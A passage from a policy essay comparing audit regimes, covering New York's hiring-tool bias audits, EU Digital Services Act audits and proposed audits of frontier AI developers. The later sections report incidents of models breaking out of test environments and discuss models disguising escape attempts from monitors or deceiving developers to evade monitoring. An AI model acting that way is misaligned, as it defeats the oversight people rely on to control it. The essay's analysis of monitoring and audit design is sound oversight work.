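Both accounts can be true if employers publish selectively. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and half have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 45 of the 50 results at or above 0.8 and one of the 50 below it, 98% of the published results will be at or above 0.8. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, but they know of one that removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. An employer may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than a city fine, so a law that requires publication without protecting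 employers who publish encourages those with the worst results not to.

Even the published reports omitted 20% of the impact ratios, because auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Many of the missing ratios concerned Indigenous applicants. The exemption is meant to avoid unreliable ratios, but a minimum group size would have served this purpose better, because reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the total. Under the current rule, an auditor may skip a group of 199 people among 10,000 applicants but has to report on a group of five among 200, whose ratio is nearly meaningless.

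Auditors also have some freedom in choosing the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) found no rule against excluding particular periods, as long as the report discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits while building software to automate them. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), also lists data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the law's problems. Both work for an auditing company, which benefits if cities require more thorough audits.

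### How the city enforced its law

The consumer department relies mainly on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

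The Comptroller's staff also checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, while the department had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. If each of the 17 concerned a different company, the two reviews disagreed about more than half the companies. The law's formula is precise, but it doesn't help inspectors decide whether an employer needed an audit.

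Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost an employer up to $547,500 a year. How well the fines deter violations also depends on the chance of detection. If the department checks 32 of 3,200 covered employers each year and detects one in 18 of the violations among them, an employer that breaks the law has a 1 in 1,800 chance of being caught. Even the maximum fine then amounts to an expected cost of about $300 a year, probably far less than the audit would cost.

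The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would make violations more likely to be detected, but employers could still avoid the law by changing how they weight a score. Federal policy may also affect what employers publish. As the EEOC retreats from its guidelines on indirect discrimination, they have less reason to fear that a low ratio will attract a federal investigation, though applicants can still sue.

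### Europe's audits of broad duties

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large online platform or search engine to pay for an independent audit every year. A service is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission names these services, so they can't decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. The list includes Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, and in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

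The audit covers many duties. Some are specific, such as keeping the documents behind risk assessments and not showing children advertising based on profiling. But the central duties are broad. Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Neither article specifies how much risk may remain.

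A delegated regulation, which is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law, tells auditors how to work. They must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit. For each duty, they can choose among three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't change the conclusion.
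- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The benchmarks are the platform's own measures of compliance, which it gives to the auditor at the start. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold. It requires tests of an algorithm only if the auditor still has reasonable doubts after other checks.

### Who decided what "timely" means

Someone has to turn the DSA's broad terms into audit criteria. Holznagel (2025) read most of the 19 reports from the first round of audits in 2024 and found, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, that auditors had generally left this to the platforms. For Facebook, the auditing firm EY copied the text of the law under the heading "Audit criteria" and added definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta, where Meta had any. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

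Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook set that threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. These numbers may be sensible, but another platform could allow itself two weeks to answer a complaint and also pass its audit, so the two positive conclusions would not be comparable.

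EY's approach also fits poorly with ISAE 3000, the standard the auditors said they followed. ISAE 3000 calls for understandable, neutral criteria, but parts of the DSA can be read in different ways, and letting the audited company decide what those parts mean raises doubts about neutrality.

Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves. Their interpretations would differ, but Holznagel considers this useful because regulators, courts and researchers could compare them and gradually agree. That may be a good way to develop the law, but until they agree, a platform could choose the auditor with the most convenient interpretation.

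Auditors also tested the same duties in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options | EY checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the year |
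| Do not target advertising with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Advertisers could choose only from an approved list of targeting options | A contract made the party controlling the data responsible for it | Software blocked advertisements that used forbidden keywords |

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it couldn't verify something, while other platforms passed with evidence that was often no stronger. This gives auditors a reason not to disclose what they couldn't check. But Solarova and colleagues worked only from the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests.

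The ban on profiling children for advertising applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, the test was the age the user had given. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 would therefore count as an adult. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform classified users with "reasonable accuracy" but did not publish an error rate.

An incomplete definition can also lead an auditor to miss a violation. Platforms have to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram had one, but campaigners complained that users had to keep selecting it. EY did not mention this as a problem. Its criterion did not specify whether users must be able to make a lasting choice, so EY had no reason to check.

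### Passed, failed or left undecided

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions on individual duties in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors. Between 2024 and 2025, positive conclusions without comments rose from 72% to 79%, positive conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

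The overall results look much worse. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The main reason is that a single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. If an audit covered 60 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 98% of services would receive a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a platform with one late report from one with twenty serious violations.

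The results for individual duties are more informative. These are from 2025:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks effectively | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors failed platforms far more often on the concrete duty to notify people than on the broad duties about risk. An auditor can check a sample of reports and find that nobody received an answer, but it is much harder to show that a measure against disinformation was not "effective". ForHumanity expects auditors who face an ambiguous criterion to presume non-compliance, but the platforms' auditors mostly passed them with comments or declined to decide.

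Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors in the first round had largely checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks. When they suggested improvements, they usually asked for clearer policies or better records. For example, a platform must assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature could have a "critical impact". Three auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when to do this, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

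Problems with evidence also arose outside the broad duties. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied how the first 19 audits had verified the data in platforms' transparency reports, such as how much content the platforms remove, and found significant difficulties.

### Declining to decide

Many conclusions were missing because of open investigations, not vague wording. Most auditors declined to give a conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen.

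That is a real possibility, and an auditor whose positive conclusion the Commission later contradicts could be sued. But Article 37 has no exception for duties under investigation, and an auditor can never rule out that someone else has better evidence. The practice also leaves the duties that most worry regulators without an independent check. Holznagel considers it unlawful. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the question as of December 2025.

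In the first audit of X, formerly Twitter, FTI Consulting showed that auditors could give conclusions on systemic risk despite an open investigation. It was the only auditor in that round to give negative ones. X had claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but could not produce it. X had also treated its policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, as purely a safety measure, and FTI objected that the policy could also create risks. FTI was also more open about some of its criteria. It used readability tests to decide whether X's terms of service were clear, and it published the benchmark.

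X rejected the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO followed guidance from an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach conclusions on duties under investigation. In the 2025 round, X had no negative conclusions on any individual duty. Part of the apparent improvement between the two rounds therefore reflects the change of auditor, and the percentages don't show how much X itself improved.

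BDO nevertheless gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. Clear rules on when an auditor may decline to give an opinion would make such results comparable, even if the duties stayed broad.

### What the Commission did next

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It bases its decisions on its own investigations, so the audits can support a case but don't decide it. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding promises from the platform and one with a fine. X was fined €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and inadequate advertising transparency, not for its handling of systemic risk.

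DSA enforcement has since become much tougher. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total fines at €870 million, including €550 million against the online marketplace AliExpress. The AliExpress fine is about a thousand times the most New York can fine for a single violation in a year. In November 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA.

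The Commission has also begun to supply some of the missing benchmarks. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting children, under which asking users their age is no longer enough by itself. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, KPMG staff expect the guidelines to influence the 2025–2026 audits. Platforms could use them as benchmarks and explain any departures. The guidelines are not binding, but they would make it harder for an auditor to accept a platform's own definition without comment.

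The third round of reports appeared in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that the writers' publication, Tech Policy Press, built from all three years of reports. New York has no official collection of audit reports, so Wright and colleagues needed 155 students to look for them.

### The two laws side by side

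The table applies the six properties that proponents want from audit criteria.

| Property | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | The impact ratio is, but outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a tool | Response times are, but "effective" mitigation has no agreed measure |
| Implementable | Yes, if the vendor shares its data | Mostly, though platforms can't be sure how much mitigation is enough |
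| Binary | For publishing an audit; the ratio has no pass mark | No; there are three conclusions, and auditors may also decline to conclude |
| Unambiguous | The formula is; the scope leaves room for argument | Some duties are; those on systemic risk are not |
| Open | The rules are public, but reports are scattered or missing | The law and the reports are public, but details of the tests are often missing |
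| Based on consensus | The city held two rounds of public comment | Lawmakers agreed on the duties, but platforms wrote many of the benchmarks alone |

New York's law words its metric better, but the EU's law is easier to enforce. The Commission knows which companies need an audit, can see whether they have published one, and can impose fines large enough to matter even to a large company. New York's department often doesn't know whom the law covers. This is partly because a regulator can keep track of two dozen services more easily than every employer in a city, so the comparison doesn't show that broad duties are generally easier to enforce than precise rules.

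Wright and colleagues propose basing the scope of New York's law on what a tool does, so that any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however the employer uses the score. They also suggest a central register and a minimum impact ratio, though any minimum would be somewhat arbitrary. The register would help even without the minimum, because the city could ask vendors for their customers' names and check which ones had not filed a report.

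The EU could make more of its duties precise without rewriting the DSA. The Commission could set a maximum time for answering complaints, require a published error rate for age checks, and specify that a user's choice of feed must last until the user changes it. Effective mitigation of a risk to public debate is harder to define precisely, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk before and after. The Commission could at least require auditors to state how they interpret that duty and to give a conclusion. It could consider these changes now, since it asked the public in December 2026 for evidence on how well the DSA works, according to its announcement *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

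Neither law deals with the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Employers in New York and platforms in the EU both choose and pay their own auditors, and X's change of auditor shows how easily a company can replace a critical auditor. Assigning auditors at random would be easier in the EU, where the Commission already has the list of companies.

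## Auditing frontier AI companies

The largest American AI developers are about to choose their own auditors too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

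1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
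4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that ignored it would break no law, although one that falsely told investors it had complied might be sued for deceiving them. The signatories left open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

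### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| The end of 2026 | To have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
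| The end of January 2027 | To have minimum standards for the controls, and to try to have independent board members review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The auditor therefore arrives up to a month before the standards do and has no deadline for finishing the audit. The board committee may meet on the day the standards are due, when the auditor will have had little or no time to apply them.

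The auditor's job also seems to have changed between September and December. In September, it was to assess the company's controls. Under the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor that monitors the models every day becomes one of the company's controls and would later have to assess its own work.

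The description of forbidden behaviour also changed, from accessing other systems in unintended ways in September to accessing them in "unexpected ways" in December. After several incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, a company might well expect another without intending it. Under the December wording, it could argue that the resulting access to other systems wasn't unexpected.

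Some conclusions don't depend on the missing standards, as these examples show:

| Conclusion | Early January 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has an internal safety team | Possible | Possible |
| The company followed its published safety policy in 2026 | Possible where the policy is specific and the company kept records | Possible on the same conditions |
| The controls meet the company's minimum standards | Impossible unless the company finishes the standards early | Possible if the standards are specific |
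| The controls worked for six months | Possible only for older controls with good records and a clear purpose | Possible |
| The company's models are safe | Impossible | Impossible without an agreed meaning of "safe" |

An accountant who follows ISAE 3000 must find the criteria suitable before accepting an engagement, so one hired in December could not yet agree to give an opinion on the new standards. The accountant could instead perform agreed-upon procedures, in which the client specifies the steps and the accountant reports the facts without an opinion. For example, the accountant could report that 212 of 230 alerts in November had a named reviewer. The accord also allows an "evaluator", such as a group that tests models, who might not be bound by accounting standards.

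Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. The same concern applies to a newly hired auditor who helps write the missing standards. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

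Even finished standards may not be demanding. If the auditor checks only whether controls are operating as intended, the company sets its own criterion. For example, a monitoring program designed to review 1% of a model's actions would pass if it reviewed 1%.

A better criterion would specify a result, such as "The monitor alerts a person within ten minutes whenever a model tries to reach a computer outside its test environment." The auditor could stage 60 such attempts without warning the monitoring staff. If the monitor caught all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar attempts. The monitor could still miss some attempts, especially if a capable model disguised them better than the auditor did.

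### A company's own promises as criteria

Until the new standards exist, an auditor can use the safety frameworks that the largest developers already publish. In these documents, a company describes which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has committed the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice create a known biological weapon. The table compares these two commitments with the accord's promise about hacking.

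| Property | Anthropic: regular risk reports | OpenAI: sufficient safeguards | Accord: no unintended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes, from publication dates | Only in part; testers can attack the safeguards, but nobody can measure the remaining risk directly | Partly, from logs, if the monitoring catches the access |
| Implementable | Yes | Probably, but OpenAI can't be sure how much is enough | Not if one incident anywhere is a breach |
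| Binary | Yes | No, because risk falls by degrees and the text sets no limit | Yes, once someone defines "unintended" |
| Unambiguous | Mostly, though a report after two months is arguably too early | No, because of "sufficiently" | No, because of "unintended" |
| Open | Anyone can read it | Anyone can read it | Anyone can read it |
| Based on consensus | The company decides | The company decides | Six companies and the president agreed |

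Anthropic's commitment is the most precise and enforceable, but it is also the least closely connected to safety, because a report can be on time and still describe an alarming risk. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days late under an earlier version of its policy, and said this posed minimal risk. An auditor applying a pass-fail criterion would have had to fail the company for the delay, yet might have no firm basis for failing another company with weak safeguards.

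An auditor can at least check how OpenAI reached its decision. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on safeguards before the company's leaders decide. The auditor could confirm that the group saw a complete report before the release and that the leaders answered the group's objections in writing.

For a criterion to test the safeguards themselves, its drafter would have to replace "sufficiently" with a specific result. For example, it could require that the model answer no more than 2 of 50 secret questions about making a pathogen when specialist testers spend 400 hours trying to get around the safeguards. This is measurable and binary, but someone has to justify both limits, and a patient attacker may spend more than 400 hours.

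The company can also change its promises. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. An auditor would then also have to assess the competitor's safeguards, probably without access to them. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. An audit report should therefore name the version of the framework the auditor used and list any commitments the company has removed since the last audit.

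*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood, Williams and colleagues, examines how outsiders could check whether a company follows its framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders some assurance, but also to cost money and, because reviewers need confidential information, to create security risks. For each practical question, such as who conducts the review and what the public learns from it, they offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company could start with the minimalist options while it works out how to protect confidential information. But "reviewed by a third party" would then mean very different amounts of checking at different companies, which is also Desai's fear about the accord.

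A compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework itself is good. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. The criteria include whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether outsiders can scrutinise the company. These criteria require judgement, so grades would probably vary between graders.

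In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against a more detailed list of 65 criteria, based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would reach only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard for an auditor to determine whether their safeguards are sufficient.

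A company can therefore get a perfect compliance review by keeping every promise in a framework that scores 10% for quality, while a company that breaks one of many strict promises cannot. If readers see only the compliance result, companies have a reason to promise less. A report could give both results, preferably from different reviewers, so that a reviewer who praised a framework doesn't have to find fault later with how it worked.

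### AVERI's levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which the non-profit AVERI and its co-authors published in January 2026. It proposes giving auditors extensive access to confidential information so they can verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

AVERI and its co-authors acknowledge that accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria are lacking. Verifying companies' claims partly makes up for this. If a company claims that its monitor reviews every action its coding agents take, that claim can serve as the criterion, and the auditor can check it against the logs. But companies choose which claims to make, and one that claims nothing about its monitoring gives the auditor nothing to check. An audit therefore also needs some questions that every company has to answer.

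AVERI's four assurance levels describe how much readers can rely on an audit. They range from an examination of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Because the levels don't rate the company itself, an audit at a high level could still find terrible safeguards.

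Under the proposal, auditors choose their own methods. Tests for AI go out of date quickly, and an auditor who finds something odd should be able to investigate it instead of returning to a checklist. A company that knows the exact procedure can also prepare for it, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

This freedom makes audit results harder to compare. Suppose two companies have equally good monitors. One auditor stages 50 crude escape attempts, and the monitor catches 48. Another stages 50 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 30. The published detection rates would be 96% and 60%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first company was much safer. Assurance levels don't solve this, because both auditors may have had the same access and worked for the same number of weeks.

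Auditors could share part of the test. An independent organisation might give every auditor the same 20 secret attempts, and each auditor would add 30 of its own. Readers could compare companies on the shared 20, and auditors could use their own 30 to look for problems the organisation had missed. Only large differences on the shared attempts would mean much, because there would be so few of them. If one monitor caught 18 and another 16, the gap could easily be luck. Readers could also use the shared attempts to check whether an auditor's own attempts were unusually easy.

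In AVERI's defence, standardising too early could commit every auditor to the same poor test. This is a good argument against a complete test manual in 2026, but a weaker one against common definitions, a minimum set of evidence and a standard report format, because these would change less often than the tests.

### What the laws provide

State laws rely heavily on the companies' own promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

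SB 53 lists the subjects a company's framework must cover, such as how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. It generally leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company. The company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the statute doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

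Unlike the accord, SB 53 makes the companies' promises legally binding and sets a penalty for breaking them. It also makes vague promises safer for the company than precise ones. A developer that promises monthly tests can be fined for missing one, but it could more easily argue that it had complied if it had promised only "regular" tests. Companies would gain less by being vague if lawmakers added a few minimum commitments, such as a maximum interval between tests.

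Texas's AI law, which applies to AI systems generally, instead refers to a technical document. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with a recognised risk management framework, such as NIST's profile for generative AI. NIST wrote that profile as voluntary guidance, and it suggests more than 200 actions, many of them broad. An auditor would have to decide which actions applied and how many the company could skip.

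Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Law or proposal | Main source of the criteria |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework, on subjects the statute lists |
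| Texas's AI law | A recognised technical document, as part of a defence |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A government decision to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, with liability for some of the harm their models cause |

A regulator could revise its criteria faster than a legislature could and apply the same ones to every company, but it would first have to write them. Under the MONITOR Act, for instance, officials would need a way to decide which models to approve, and until they published one, developers would have little more guidance than an employer told to "be fair".

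The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's published blueprint for federal law on related grounds. The blueprint reads as a list of duties, but the most important ones, including third-party audits, have "unstated prerequisites" and would have to come in a certain order. The White House deadlines have the same problem because the companies have to hire auditors before they write the standards.

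### Certificates for management and tests of products

A frontier company can already buy certification, though the certificate may not cover its models. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. It lists 38 controls, and the company must explain which it applies and why it leaves out the others. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets rules for certifiers, such as how competent their auditors must be. It should make certificates more consistent, but it adds no tests of AI models.

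Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a process for finding and handling risks, but not that a given model refuses dangerous requests. A company could carefully assess a risk, record its decision to accept it, and release a harmful model without losing its certificate.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing the product. Agents are programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records. The standard comes from AIUC, a company that also arranges insurance for agents. AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' association, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls, such as those for security. Desai writes that the combination includes quarterly technical tests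 of the agents.

These tests could reveal that an agent gives customers' data to anyone who asks, which a review of the company's policies might miss. But they cover agents that businesses sell or use, while the accord also covers models during training. Passing AIUC-1 wouldn't show that a developer keeps an unreleased model inside its test environment.

### When the criteria fall behind the models

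Even a good test can miss a new kind of danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents from 2026 in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. A criterion limited to how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests would have missed all of these, and a company could have passed it a week before such an incident. Critics of fixed criteria can fairly argue that a certificate for passing would have been worse than no certificate if it had persuaded people to worry less.

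Short validity periods for audit certificates help when the model changes but the danger is already known. If a company updates its model every month and an auditor tests it once a year, the latest test is about six versions old on average. With quarterly tests, it is one or two versions old. But repeating the same test four times a year won't find a danger that the test doesn't cover, and it quadruples the cost unless the auditor can automate the work.

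Requiring developers to disclose incidents can reveal dangers that nobody has written a test for. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition was written before the incidents of 2026. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the incident might not qualify. A broader definition, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, would catch more incidents but also produce more trivial reports.

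Broad duties can adapt without a new definition, provided that someone with expertise and authority applies them. The accord's wording is as broad as a duty of care, but the only outside expert is one the company hires, and no regulator or court can overrule the company and that expert. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would give governments a role that the accord does not. It proposes that they set safety standards and test the most advanced models before release, alongside the companies' own tests and third-party assessments. Microsoft did not sign the accord and, like every developer, has an interest in what such rules contain.

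The companies could reduce this weakness in the contracts they sign this month. A contract could require the auditor to report any serious danger it finds to the board committee, even if the company has met every criterion. The EDPB similarly asks auditors to record their doubts about a company that follows the letter of a rule. If the committee doesn't respond within, say, 30 days, the contract could let the auditor publish the warning, removing only the details that would help an attacker.
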